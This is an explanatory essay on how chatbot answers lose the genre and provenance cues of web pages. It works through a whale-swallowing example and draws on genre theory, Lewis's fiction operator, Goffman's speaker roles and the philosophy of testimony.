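# Loss of genre and provenance cues when chatbots replace browsing

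## What a page tells readers about itself, and what a chatbot answer leaves out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in conversation. Many people now ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and get a written answer instead of a list of pages. The answer may draw on an encyclopedia, a forum, a song and a scripture, but the reader sees it all in the same style on one screen. Librarians, media researchers and computer scientists have taken an interest in what readers lose by this. Much of the loss is that a chatbot's answer often leaves out what a web page usually shows, namely what kind of text a claim comes from and where the claim started.

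### One question, answered twice

A reader who asks a search engine whether anyone has ever survived inside a whale, for example, and opens the results will find several kinds of text.

An encyclopedia article covers James Bartley (1870–1909), the central figure in a late-nineteenth-century story. A sperm whale supposedly swallowed him off the Falkland Islands, and his crewmates found him alive in its stomach days later. The article traces the story to an unsigned item in a St. Louis newspaper, which other papers reprinted, including the *Yarmouth Mercury* in England on 22 August 1891. Footnote numbers follow these details. Even a reader who knows nothing about whales can see that the encyclopedia is documenting a story without confirming that Bartley survived being swallowed.

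Reddit is a discussion site whose members post under user names and vote one another's posts up or down. In June 2021 Michael Packard, a lobster diver, took questions in a thread there the day after a humpback whale caught him in its mouth off Cape Cod. BroBible's *Man Who Was Swallowed By A Whale Hosts Insane ‘AMA’ Reddit Thread* gives the user name, bloxiefox, and mentions the photograph of Packard that served as verification. BroBible wrote that a whale had swallowed him, but Packard insisted in the thread that it could not have swallowed him fully, according to The Independent's *Fisherman caught in whale’s mouth says he felt its tongue convulsing*.

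The fiction among the results is a Newfoundland folk song, "Jack Was Every Inch a Sailor", a comic retelling of the Jonah story with a whaler as its hero. The encyclopedia's page on the song has a box with the line "Genre: Folk song", and a banner above the text warns that the article has multiple issues. The Book of Jonah is on a Bible site, in numbered verses. *Humpback whales can't swallow a human. Here's why* (Hobson, 2021), a magazine article, explains that swallowing a person is physically impossible for all but one species of whale.

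Now suppose that a chatbot answers the same question in one paragraph:

> Yes, though it is very rare. James Bartley spent days in the stomach of a sperm whale near the Falkland Islands before his crewmates found him alive. Jonah came out of a great fish after three days. Jack, a Newfoundland whaler, defeated the whale that swallowed him. In 2021 the lobster diver Michael Packard spent about thirty seconds in a humpback's mouth off Cape Cod and escaped with minor injuries.

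This paragraph is an extreme case made up for illustration, not a chatbot's answer. A current model would very probably put "in the Bible" before Jonah's name, and readers would probably recognize the song as a song. Bartley's story is harder to judge because the sentence about him has a name, a place and a species of whale, just like the sentence about Packard. On the web, the two stories differed mostly in what surrounded them. Bartley's appeared in an unsigned newspaper item, while Packard's came with a photograph and a crowd of questioners.

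### Genre, provenance and the signs of them

*Genre* means a recognised kind of text, such as an encyclopedia entry, satire or forum post, with shared expectations about its purpose and how to read it. *Provenance* means where a claim came from and how it reached the reader. A text's genre does not always reflect the provenance of its claims. Bartley's story reaches modern readers in a sober genre, the encyclopedia entry, but it comes from an anonymous newspaper item.

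A *source cue* is any sign of genre or provenance that a reader can notice. Facts about a claim's origin that aren't visible on the page don't count, because they don't help the reader.

Library researchers also use the word *container* for the form in which a text was published, such as a book, journal, newspaper or blog. One container can hold many genres, as a newspaper holds reports, obituaries and horoscopes. Russo and Townsend (2026), in *Links as Evidence, Ads as Clues*, point out that readers could once feel the difference between a newspaper and a scholarly book in their hands, and that a browser window makes the two seem more alike. Librarians call this container collapse. Web pages already gave readers fewer cues about the container than print did, so a comparison between browsing and chatbots shouldn't assume that every text on the web was clearly marked.

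The whale pages still carried many cues. Layout, disclaimers, style, and replies and votes are mainly cues of genre. A numbered verse looks like scripture, and a column of replies under user names looks like a forum. The byline and the date are mainly cues of provenance. A site's name is both kinds of cue, since "Reddit" indicates where the text was published and what sort of writing to expect there. This sorting is rough, since replies can also expose a false claim about who is posting.

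Russo and Townsend, librarians at the University of New Mexico, asked 15 undergraduates to think aloud while judging websites on topics they chose. The students took advertisements as a sign that money was involved, and they often took links as proof of research without opening them. One called a *National Geographic* article "scholarly" because it seemed accurate and well researched. These are early findings from a small group, but they show that a cue readers notice and use can still lead them to misidentify a page's genre.

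### Where the cues drop out

A chatbot can produce an answer in two ways, and the cues disappear at different points in each.

The first way relies on training alone. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and software reduces each page to its running text, removing the design, the pictures, most of the menus, and often the vote counts. The model then predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in that text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve the predictions. Any byline left in the text affects the weights as other words do, but the weights contain no record linking a statement to the page it came from. Further training, on examples and ratings of good replies, gives the model its conversational manner. It then answers in the assistant's style rather than that of a forum or the Bible, although it can still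 imitate either on request.

The second way adds *retrieval*, which means fetching documents when the user asks a question. The system turns the question into a search, fetches some of the pages it finds, converts them to plain text and selects the passages that look relevant. It gives the model those passages, usually with each page's title and address, and the model writes an answer from them. The interface may then attach *citations*, which are links or references tied to particular claims. Products differ in the details, but the table shows the usual steps.

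| Cue | In the whale example | Mainly a sign of | Answer from training: drops out at | Answer from retrieval: drops out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site name | Reddit | Genre and provenance | Text extraction, unless the developer keeps it | Writing; may return in a citation |
| Layout | Numbered verses, fact box | Genre | Text extraction | Conversion to plain text |
| Byline | Melissa Hobson; bloxiefox | Provenance | Prediction training, which blends it with everything else | Passage selection or writing |
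| Date | 22 August 1891 | Provenance | Prediction training | Passage selection or writing |
| Disclaimer | "Multiple issues" banner | Genre | Text extraction or prediction training | Passage selection, if the passage comes from further down the page |
| Replies and votes | Questions to Packard | Genre | Text extraction (votes); prediction training (replies) | Conversion or passage selection |
| Style | A song's chorus | Genre | Conversational training | Writing |

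The right-hand column has a practical consequence. When a chatbot works by retrieval, the model normally receives the site's name and omits it only when writing the answer. A developer could change that with an instruction. When the answer comes from training alone, the model has at best a learned association between a claim and the sort of place where such claims appear. If asked where the Bartley story comes from, it may well be right, but it is answering from memory, not consulting a record.

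In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how often chatbot answers refer to outside sources, using 489,283 pairs of answer and user reply from two collections of real conversations. Where the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked, 31.9% of the answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address.

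Biswas and Lin describe the gap as the difference between suggesting that evidence exists and giving the user something to inspect. Their example is "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday", which mentions a notice without showing it. Such an *attributing phrase*, meaning words that tie a claim to its source, still provides some of what a page would have shown, because the reader learns that the source is an official notice and not a forum post. The reader learns very little from a vaguer phrase like "research shows", and the 31.9% count includes both kinds. The figure for links is probably too low for current products, because the conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025 and the saved records do not always preserve the links that users saw.

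Removing a text's original form also has benefits. In *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, Fang describes an AI intermediary that may take a sentence or two from a 2,000-word essay, or only its meaning, so that information "can exist without a container at all". Fang's subject is the future of journalism, and the essay is hopeful. Millions of people can get a public health study or a city budget, but very few can understand one, and a system that rewrites such documents for each reader could change that. The rewriting that makes the study readable also removes its layout and style. Anyone who wants to restore those cues has to either keep the plain language as well or explain why it is worth giving up.

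### How many people get information this way

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information, and only 13% use them to get news. In August 2024, Pew found that 33% had ever used a chatbot, though it worded the question differently.

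More people are seeing AI answers without going to a chatbot, because search engines now place a generated summary above their results. Pew's August 2026 survey found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy (2026) notes in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that the rise may partly reflect people noticing the summaries more.

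The pattern holds outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* covers nine countries, from Argentina to Japan. *AI is becoming an information gateway*, by Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, says that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Asked why they use AI, 64% chose the convenience of a faster and easier answer, and 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Most people, then, moved to chatbots for convenience, not because they had compared sources and preferred the chatbot's. Still, 75% of those who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers.

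Chatbot use for news is much lower. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, a judgment that source cues used to help readers make for themselves.

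Chatbots have not fully replaced browsing so far. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults still get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true. But people who use AI for information told Simon and his colleagues that they now use search engines less, and search pages increasingly open with a generated paragraph.

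### The argument in outline

The worry about lost cues and the remedy people most naturally propose can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. The kind of text a claim comes from, and the claim's origin, bear on what one should believe.
2. Readers use cues of kind and origin when they decide what to believe.
3. Chatbot answers remove those cues.
4. Citations do not restore them.

**Conclusion:** models should mark the kind of source they are relaying.

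This is a reconstruction to be tested, combining points that different researchers make for different purposes, and each premise is disputed. One objection to the first is that a claim is true or false whoever makes it, and a reader with good evidence for it can ignore where it first appeared. The second is harder to defend given that the New Mexico students tended to call everything they saw "a website" or "an article". The third is too strong because many answers contain at least a phrase of attribution, although Google's search summaries did pass on a forum joke as cooking advice in 2024. The fourth depends largely on how many readers follow links, because those who do get every cue on the page back at once.

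Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if models can tell kinds of sources apart well enough to label them correctly, and if readers notice the labels and judge better because of them. Labelling the Bartley story "encyclopedia" would describe the page accurately but inform the reader less well than "an unsigned newspaper story from the 1890s".

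## Genre: what kind of claim a text makes

Readers often learn what claim a text makes from its genre. A singer who performs "Jack Was Every Inch a Sailor" is not claiming that a Newfoundland whaler really beat the whale that swallowed him, and anyone who searched the whaling records to refute the song would have misunderstood it. The objection that a claim is true or false whoever makes it assumes that the reader already knows what the claim is.

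Readers rarely notice that they rely on genre to tell what kind of claim a text makes, because they usually know the genre in advance. In a passage quoted in Stacie Friend's *Imagining Fact and Fiction* (2008), the philosopher Gregory Currie imagined readers who did not know whether Darwin's *The Origin of Species* was "sober science or Borgesian fantasy on a grand scale". (Jorge Luis Borges wrote stories in the form of learned articles.) These readers could read the whole book and still not know whether Darwin was describing real pigeons.

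### Pomata, Miller and the meaning of "epistemic genre"

In *The Medical Case Narrative*, the historian of medicine Gianna Pomata (2014) uses *epistemic genre* ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) for kinds of text that develop alongside scientific practices. Examples include the treatise, the textbook, the encyclopedia, the medical recipe and the case history. Pomata thinks the form of these texts is part of the inquiry, whereas historians had mostly called them literary genres, as if form were only a matter of presentation.

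Her main example is the *Epidemics*, a set of Greek medical books from about 410 to 350 BCE with more than three hundred case narratives. One entry says that rounded sputum indicates delirium, "as with the man of Plinthion". In another, the writer wonders whether a patient was pregnant and admits not knowing. Galen, the most influential physician of antiquity, described the books as notes, not treatises for publication. A reader who knows this will take the line about sputum as a working rule that a physician drew from his patients, not as settled doctrine.

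Carolyn Miller approached genre through the study of rhetoric in her 1984 article "Genre as Social Action". Her retrospective, *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, defines a genre as a typified response to a recurring situation. People meet the same sort of situation repeatedly and settle on a usual way of handling it in words. On this view, a text is an obituary because of what people do with it when someone dies.

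Miller had been trying to explain the failure of the Environmental Impact Statement, which the US Congress began to require from federal agencies in 1969. By 1975 agencies had produced about 10,000 of them, all with the same title and legal function. But scientists, lawyers and officials wanted different things from them, and by the end of 1977 opponents had filed 938 lawsuits. Miller concluded that the early statements, despite their shared label, were not a genre in her sense, because their readers and writers did not agree on what the documents were for.

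Pomata uses the term *epistemic genre* for genres whose purpose is to produce knowledge. A wider use is more convenient for comparing the pages that turn up in a web search. In this wider sense, the epistemic genre of any text is its genre considered only for what readers can learn from it about what the text claims, on what grounds, and who answers for errors. Pomata would not call a folk song an epistemic genre, but the song has one in the wider sense, because listeners who recognize it as a folk song know that the singer is not reporting an event.

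### Format, style, platform and reliability

Several other properties of a text tend to go along with its genre, and readers can easily confuse them with it.

Format is one cue to a text's genre. Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* has the format of a scholarly edition, with a 999-line poem followed by a long commentary, but it is a novel, and Nabokov invented both the poet and the commentator. Stacie Friend points out in *Fiction as a Genre* (2012) that the book's lack of the usual narrative structure doesn't lead anyone to deny that it is fiction.

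Writing style is not a reliable guide to genre either. Simon Winchester's *The Surgeon of Crowthorne* describes the thoughts of a frightened deserter in the American Civil War as a novelist would, but the book is a researched history of the beginnings of the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Friend notes that some critics who enjoyed the prose complained that Winchester had included details without giving evidence for them, a complaint that would make no sense about a novel.

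A platform can hold several genres. In 2004 Miller and her student Dawn Shepherd analysed the blog as a single genre in which people revealed themselves and shaped their identities. Five years later they had to add the public affairs blog, which also had links, time stamps and posts in reverse chronological order but served a different purpose. Miller now calls the blog a medium that can support many genres. A reader who knows only that a text appeared on a blog can therefore infer little about whether the writer was confiding, campaigning or reporting.

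A text's genre is also separate from its reliability. James Frey presented *A Million Little Pieces* as a memoir of drug abuse, and readers were outraged to learn that he had fabricated much of it. The same sentences published as a novel would not have caused that outrage. Likewise, an encyclopedia entry full of mistakes is still an encyclopedia entry, and the mistakes count against it because encyclopedia entries are supposed to be accurate.

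### Six genres compared

The table sets out the usual expectations for six genres. Individual texts depart from them, and forum posts vary most.

| Genre | What the author commits to | What counts as an error | Who answers for it | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | A fair summary of what good sources establish | A false statement, a misreported source, a slanted omission | The publisher, or the volunteer editors as a group | A first account of the subject and a route to its sources |
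| News report | These events happened and these people said these things, as far as the reporter could find out | A wrong fact, a misquotation, a missing correction | The reporter, the editor and the publisher | Evidence about an event, as known on that date |
| Satire | A judgement of its target, but not the literal truth of its sentences | Misjudging the target, or relying on a false belief about it | The writer and the publication | Comment on the target, but no evidence that the described events took place |
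| Fiction | Nothing about the invented events; often accuracy about the real setting | A contradiction in the story, or a careless mistake about the setting | The author, for craft and background | Knowledge of the story, and ideas to check elsewhere |
| Forum post | Depends on the thread: an experience, an opinion, advice or a joke | A lie about the experience, or bad advice | The poster, often only under a user name; other members may object | One person's word, read with the replies |
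| Scripture | Depends on the passage and on the community that reads it | In passing it on: wrong wording, wrong book, wrong translation. Whether the text itself can err is in dispute | Translators and publishers for the wording; religious communities for the teaching | Exact quotation with book, verse and translation, and a name for whoever is interpreting it |

The columns are independent. A satirist and a novelist both write sentences that are literally false, but the satirist is making a point about a real target, and readers can fairly say that the point is wrong. A forum poster describing what happened to her can assert it as firmly as a reporter would, but she usually has no editor and may not give her name.

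### Scripture

Scripture fits the table badly because it is partly a genre and partly a status. The Bible contains laws, letters, poems, genealogies and stories, and believers treat all of them as sacred. But someone writing a psalm makes a different kind of commitment from someone writing a law.

Exact wording matters more in scripture than in most texts. In the Hebrew text of Jonah, a "great fish" swallows him. The King James Version also has a fish in Jonah but a "whale" in Matthew 12:40, where Jesus refers to the story, and several recent translations use "huge fish" or "sea monster" in that verse. Whether the Bible says a whale swallowed Jonah therefore depends on the book and the translation. Many Muslims regard only the Arabic text as the Quran and treat a translation as an interpretation of its meaning. A loose paraphrase that would be harmless for an encyclopedia entry can lose what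 a reader of scripture was looking for, and a chatbot that misquotes a verse has made a mistake even if it keeps the gist.

Religious communities also differ over the *canon*, the list of books that count as scripture. In the Book of Tobit, a large fish leaps from a river and tries to swallow a young man's foot. Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include Tobit as scripture, while the Jewish Bible and most Protestant Bibles do not. The claim "The Bible says that a fish tried to swallow a man's foot" is therefore true of only some Bibles.

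Readers also differ on how much authority a text has. For many Jews, Christians and Muslims, Jonah is a prophet whose story should guide how they live, though believers disagree about whether the fish is history or parable. Scholars, many of them believers, study when the book was written, how its wording changed and how its first readers understood it. Someone outside these religions may read Jonah as literature, or as evidence of what others believe. All these readers can agree on what the book contains without accepting one another's views of it.

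### What happens when the attributing phrase goes

A small piece of grammar lets readers with different beliefs agree about a text. Philosophers have studied it mostly in connection with fiction. In *Truth in fiction*, David Lewis (1978) proposed that some talk about stories is best understood with an *operator* such as "in such-and-such fiction", either spoken or tacit. An operator turns one sentence into another that is true under different conditions. For example, "Jack beat the whale" becomes "In the song, Jack beat the whale".

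Lewis uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been, to determine whether "In the story, *p*" is true. He considers only worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, and keeps the ones that differ least from the actual world. The sentence is true if *p* is true in the worlds that remain. He also offers a version that starts from what the storyteller's community believed about the world.

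A claim that is true in a story need not be true in reality, because the worlds that Lewis considers exclude our own, where people tell the story as fiction. It need not be false either, since whales live in the sea both in the song and in reality. Even if a real Jack had by coincidence done everything in the song, the singer would not be passing on knowledge of him. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) likewise argues that Conan Doyle's tales would not be a record of Sherlock Holmes's deeds even if those deeds had happened by coincidence.

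Phrases such as "a forum user says" and "the text teaches" differ in detail from Lewis's operator, since they report what someone wrote or meant rather than what is true in an imagined world. But deleting them has the same effect as deleting the operator.

| With the attributing phrase | This is false if | After deletion | This is false if |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the song, Jack beat the whale | The song has no such event | Jack beat the whale | No such whaler did so |
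| A forum user says that a whale held him in its mouth | The user posted no such thing | A whale held a man in its mouth | It never happened |
| The Book of Jonah teaches that Jonah spent three days in a fish | The book does not teach this | Jonah spent three days in a fish | He did not |

In each row, a reader could check the first sentence by opening the text, but would need evidence from outside the text to check the second. The deletion turns a true report into an assertion that may be false. The assertion may also be true, as with Michael Packard, the lobster diver who answered questions on Reddit, but a reader can't tell which from the shortened sentence.

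The third row has a further difficulty, because people who agree on every word of Jonah can disagree about what it teaches. Some would say it teaches that Jonah spent three days in a fish, others that it uses a story to teach mercy towards one's enemies. A claim beginning "the book says" is easier to check than one beginning "the book teaches", which includes somebody's interpretation.

A reader can still infer the bare claim from the attributed one by adding the premise that the source is right on this matter. Someone who believes that the Book of Jonah teaches history, and that whatever it teaches is true, can validly conclude that Jonah spent three days in a fish. A writer who drops "in the Book of Jonah" assumes this premise for the reader without saying so. Replacing the phrase with "according to an old myth" also takes a side, by denying the premise. Keeping the phrase leaves the premise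 open, so believers and outsiders can both accept the sentence.

Readers use genre to judge when they can reasonably assume that what a text says is true. The assumption is usually reasonable for an encyclopedia entry, sometimes for a forum post, and never for the invented events in a novel. For many sources it is harmless, and a statement of the boiling point of water doesn't need "according to the encyclopedia" in front of it.

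Keeping one attributing phrase isn't always enough, because sources quote other sources. Lewis discusses an Australian song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of his skills and falsely claims to be "duke of every blasted thing". "In the song, Dave is duke of everything" is therefore wrong even about the song, because he only says he is. Similarly, an encyclopedia records that a newspaper reported that a sailor, James Bartley, had survived inside a sperm whale. "According to the encyclopedia, Bartley survived" cites a respectable source but misreports it, because the encyclopedia records only the newspaper's claim.

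Merging sources can also produce a claim found in none of them. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. Lewis argues that each location is true in the stories, but the claim that Watson had both wounds is not. Similarly, in the Christmas story, Matthew has the wise men and Luke has the shepherds, so a summary that puts them together at the manger under "the Gospels say" describes a scene that is in neither book.

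### Who stands behind a chatbot's words

When an attributing phrase disappears, the reader also loses sight of who was responsible for the claim. The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into several roles in *Forms of Talk* (1981), and *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) lists them. The *animator* produces the talk, the *author* composes the words, and the *principal* is the party socially responsible for what is said. A *figure* is a character whom the talk depicts. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a president, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the president is the principal.

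A chatbot is the animator of its answers. It is also the author of most of them, since the model selects the words, though less so when it copies a passage from a retrieved page. The principal is harder to identify. A chatbot has no career to lose, and nobody can sue it. Its developer shaped its general behaviour but has not seen the particular answer, and usually displays a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Packard took responsibility for his own story about the humpback, but he never agreed to do so for a chatbot's rewording of it.

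An attributing phrase partly solves this. "Packard says that the whale held him for about thirty seconds" shows the reader that the claim is Packard's. Without "Packard says", the sentence has the form people use when they vouch for a claim themselves, but it isn't clear that anyone has vouched for this one.

The developer should arguably count as the principal, much as a newspaper is responsible for its unsigned articles, and courts or custom may well settle on that. "Chatbot answer" is arguably also becoming a genre in Miller's sense, a familiar response to a familiar situation, which users have learned to treat as probably right but worth checking. That would give readers some guidance, but the guidance would be the same for every sentence, which makes it too cautious for the boiling point of water and too generous for the story of James Bartley.

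### Does the category change the correct reading?

The best-known argument that a text's meaning depends on its genre comes from the philosophy of art. A sceptic might accept the points above about responsibility but still hold that the words mean the same thing wherever a bookseller shelves them.

In "Categories of Art" (1970), Kendall Walton imagined a society without painting whose artists make *guernicas*, reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but with bulges and jagged edges sticking out from the wall. To people in that society, Picasso's picture would be a flat guernica. Walton thought they would find it cold, restful or dull, although we look at the same surface and find it violent and dynamic.

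Walton's explanation is that a feature is *standard* for a category if it helps to place a work there, *variable* if it doesn't affect whether the work belongs, and *contra-standard* if it tends to exclude the work. Flatness is standard for paintings, so we ignore it. For the same reason, nobody takes a marble bust to represent a pale man severed at the chest.

Walton was writing about how art looks and sounds, and Friend connects his idea to justified belief. She defines a genre as a way of classifying works where knowing the classification helps readers interpret and evaluate them correctly, and she argues that fiction and non-fiction are both genres. Her example is Winchester's passage about the deserter, who is exhausted, scared, and sure that his side won't miss him. Readers who take the passage as non-fiction have good reason to ask how Winchester could know what the man was thinking,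 because it implies that he was real. That question doesn't arise if they read it as fiction, since he may never have existed.

For Friend, whether a reading is correct depends on the text's features, the category the author intended, and the conventions of the time, and none of these is decisive alone. Abell (2015), in *Genre, Interpretation and Evaluation*, argues that purposes, not features, distinguish genres. Their dispute matters less here than in aesthetics, because both hold that genre affects interpretation. But Abell's view makes it easier to say what a plain-text rewrite removes. On her account, style and layout are evidence of a text's purpose, so a rewrite can remove that evidence while the text keeps its purpose.

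In *Aesthetic Properties* (2020), Walton qualifies his own theory by saying that the category that matters is the one in which people correctly perceive a work, even if the work does not belong to it. He mostly accepts Friend's extension of the theory to literature, where a reader may keep experiencing a book as a detective story long after forgetting what first gave that impression. If he is right, a reader who starts with the wrong category may keep it for the whole text.

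The psychological studies that Friend reviews give mixed evidence on whether readers take texts as they should. Researchers gave different people the same story, labelled "fiction" for some and "non-fiction" for others. Those who thought it was fiction were less inclined to believe its claims about characters and events, but no less inclined to believe its claims about the world in general. Friend suggests that the "fiction" label weakens scrutiny, and that readers assume a novelist would not bother to invent background facts. Knowing the genre therefore does not make readers more careful about everything in a text, which limits how well labels can protect them.

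### Hard cases

The definition ought to work for texts that seem to be two things at once.

*Fiction in the form of an official report.* The SCP Foundation is a website whose volunteers write horror stories as the files of an imaginary agency, with item numbers and containment procedures. A chatbot user has already taken text in this style for fact. The writers claim nothing about real events, and a reader who found a physical impossibility in a file would not ask for a correction, so the files are fiction by the definition. But almost everything in the text suggests a report. The signs that it is a story are mostly outside the text, in the site, its description of itself and the other entries. Worth and McBratnie say in *In Defense of Genre Blending* that readers should not look for genre exclusively in the properties of the text, and with the SCP files, doing so could mislead them. Software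 that extracts the running text of such a page can keep the features that suggest a report and discard the signs that it is fiction.

Gore Vidal wrote seven historical novels to introduce readers to American history as he understood it. Two invented families run through the series, though they hardly appear in *Lincoln*. Lewis writes that the author and readers of such a book may share an understanding that the fiction will not depart from what the author believes is true on general questions, and sometimes on particular ones. Readers can then learn facts from the novel if the author is well informed and honest, but Lewis warns that an author may be mistaken, or may exploit the understanding to deceive. The author commits to the truth of only some parts of such a book, and readers can't tell which parts from the label "novel."

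Suppose a whale biologist, posting on a forum under the pseudonym "krillfan22", explains why humpbacks can't swallow people. Her post may be more accurate than an encyclopedia article, but it is still a forum post, because no editor has checked it, readers can't see her qualifications, and she answers for errors only under a user name. If she later proves her identity to the moderators, readers have better grounds for believing her because they know more about the claim's provenance, but its genre is the same.

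A parodist can use accurate statistics without vouching for each of them, so a reader who repeats them is right by luck. In an extreme case, Malcolm Muggeridge, once the editor of the British humour magazine *Punch*, supposedly said that the best parody of a certain letter in *The Times* would be to reprint it word for word in *Punch*. The words and the author, in Goffman's sense, would be the same, but the letter writer meant what he wrote and *Punch* would be printing it to mock it. This is the hardest case for the view that meaning is all in the words, but the definition handles it easily because both the claim and the party behind it have changed.

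The definition fits historical novels least well, because different sentences in the same text can make different kinds of claim. The genre of the whole text is only a rough guide to which sentences make which kind.

### Are genres too fluid to be informative?

Scholars of genre agree that genres change. According to NC State News (2014), Miller sees genres as social actions, so old ones die and new ones emerge all the time. She says her first study of blogs was out of date before it appeared. Pomata compares genres to evolving populations, in which no single member represents the whole, and she calls the boundary between literary and epistemic genres very blurry in places. The medical case history has crossed that boundary. In *Epistemic Genres as a Conceptual Tool in the History of Chinese Medicine* (2022), Hanson summarises Pomata's finding that once medieval doctrine had hardened, doctors'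 cases could become anecdotes that people valued as entertainment. If genres shift like this, perhaps readers can't learn anything dependable from labels such as "news report" or "forum post".

The vagueness of genre boundaries is the weaker part of this objection. A genre label can be informative without a precise boundary, just as an invitation for the evening is informative even though nobody can say exactly when evening begins. Friend also argues that there are fewer borderline cases than there seem to be, because a work with unusual features can still clearly belong to its genre. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, for example, is non-fiction even though it uses the techniques of a novel.

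Changes in genre conventions over time are a more serious problem. Roman historians insisted that history must be true, but they also invented speeches for the generals they wrote about. Friend says that readers were not supposed to believe what the speeches contained. Historians began to give up the practice only in the late sixteenth century. A modern reader who knows only that the *Annals* of Tacitus is a work of history will wrongly believe the speeches. Tacitus's own audience knew the convention, so the genre helped them judge what to believe, but readers from another time need someone to explain its conventions.

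On the web, readers' expectations of a genre can change within a few years and can differ between groups at the same time. Regular members of a forum know which threads are jokes. Miller advises scholars to look to the categories that a society's members actually use instead of theoretically neat classifications, and for a forum that means asking the regulars. Outsiders, including most people who reach a thread through a search engine, may misread it even when they can see every vote and user name. They often need more than the name of the genre. They learn more from "a joke in a forum thread" than from "a forum post", just as they learn more from "a speech that Tacitus, like other Roman historians, was free to invent" than from "a Roman history".

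## Provenance: why the origin of a claim matters to whether one should believe it

A reader can understand what a text claims and still not know whether to believe it. In 1961 the information scientist Brian Vickery described two ways to answer someone who asks how high Mount Everest is. One can state the height or name the volume and page of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that gives it. Sundin (2025), in *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation*, retells the example and remarks that people who don't know the subject will find the direct answer harder to evaluate. Sundin gives the direct answer as 9,002 feet, which is about 20,000 feet too low, probably because somebody dropped a digit in copying. A mountaineer would notice the error at once, but a child would need the volume and page to find it.

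In 1983, Patrick Wilson named three things a reader can use to decide whether to trust a text: its author, its publication history, and how plausible its content seems. Sundin draws on Wilson to argue that AI-generated text leaves only plausibility. This is too strong for an answer with citations, and readers can also consider how often a chatbot has been right before. But someone who sees a sentence with no stated origin has to judge it largely by whether it sounds right. A reader who doesn't know mountains, for example, would find a height of 9,002 feet plausible.

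Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything one person tells another, whether in court or in ordinary conversation. They disagree about what a hearer needs in order to reasonably believe it.

### Trust for a reason, or trust by default

Elizabeth Fricker holds that an adult hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* classes this view as reductionist, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The hearer notices what the speaker said, remembers how reliable such speakers have been, and infers that the statement is probably true. For example, Fricker thinks it would be gullible to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website just because one has no particular reason to doubt them.

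Fricker also argues that hearers should judge testimony category by category, rather than assign all of it a single level of reliability. Most people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less reliable about politics, so an average over both is a poor guide to either. The encyclopedia's discussion categorizes testimony by subject, but the same reasoning applies to kinds of text.

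Tony Coady and Tyler Burge defend trust by default. Coady points out that nobody has personally checked enough history, medicine and biology to establish that people are generally right about them. If hearers needed that sort of evidence, they could reasonably believe almost nothing they were told. Burge holds that people may accept whatever someone presents to them as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Critics of Fricker's view also give the example of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows almost nothing about him, yet it seems reasonable for her to follow his directions.

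Jennifer Lackey offers a counterexample to the view that we may believe what we are told unless we have evidence against it. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but she has no reason to believe it either. For all she knows, the notebook is a novel. Lackey takes a middle position, in which the hearer needs enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

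The origin of a chatbot's claim matters on each of these views. On Fricker's view, a reader who can't see where a sentence came from has to rely on the chatbot's general record. Coady and Burge let her believe the sentence by default, as long as she has no grounds for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish doubts that a hearer has from doubts that her evidence ought to give her, and either kind can make belief unreasonable. Someone who knows that chatbots learn from novels and joke threads arguably ought to have doubts about any surprising sentence, and seeing its origin could settle them. On Lackey's view, a reader might do everything right and still not gain knowledge, because the sentence came from someone unreliable.

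### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still casually watch everyone's path, and pay closer attention to anyone who looks absent-minded or aggressive. On this account, vigilance is compatible with trust unless the trust is blind.

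Sperber and colleagues divide vigilance into attention to the source and attention to the content. A good source has to be competent, meaning she has real information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both vary with the topic and the situation. Their example is Joan, who is generally a good guide to Japanese prints but is less reliable when she has one to sell.

Such fine adjustment takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Trustworthiness ratings from the two conditions correlated at 0.73, slightly more than attractiveness ratings did. A chatbot makes a general impression easy to form, because the reader deals with one apparent speaker whose manner hardly changes from chemistry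 to folklore.

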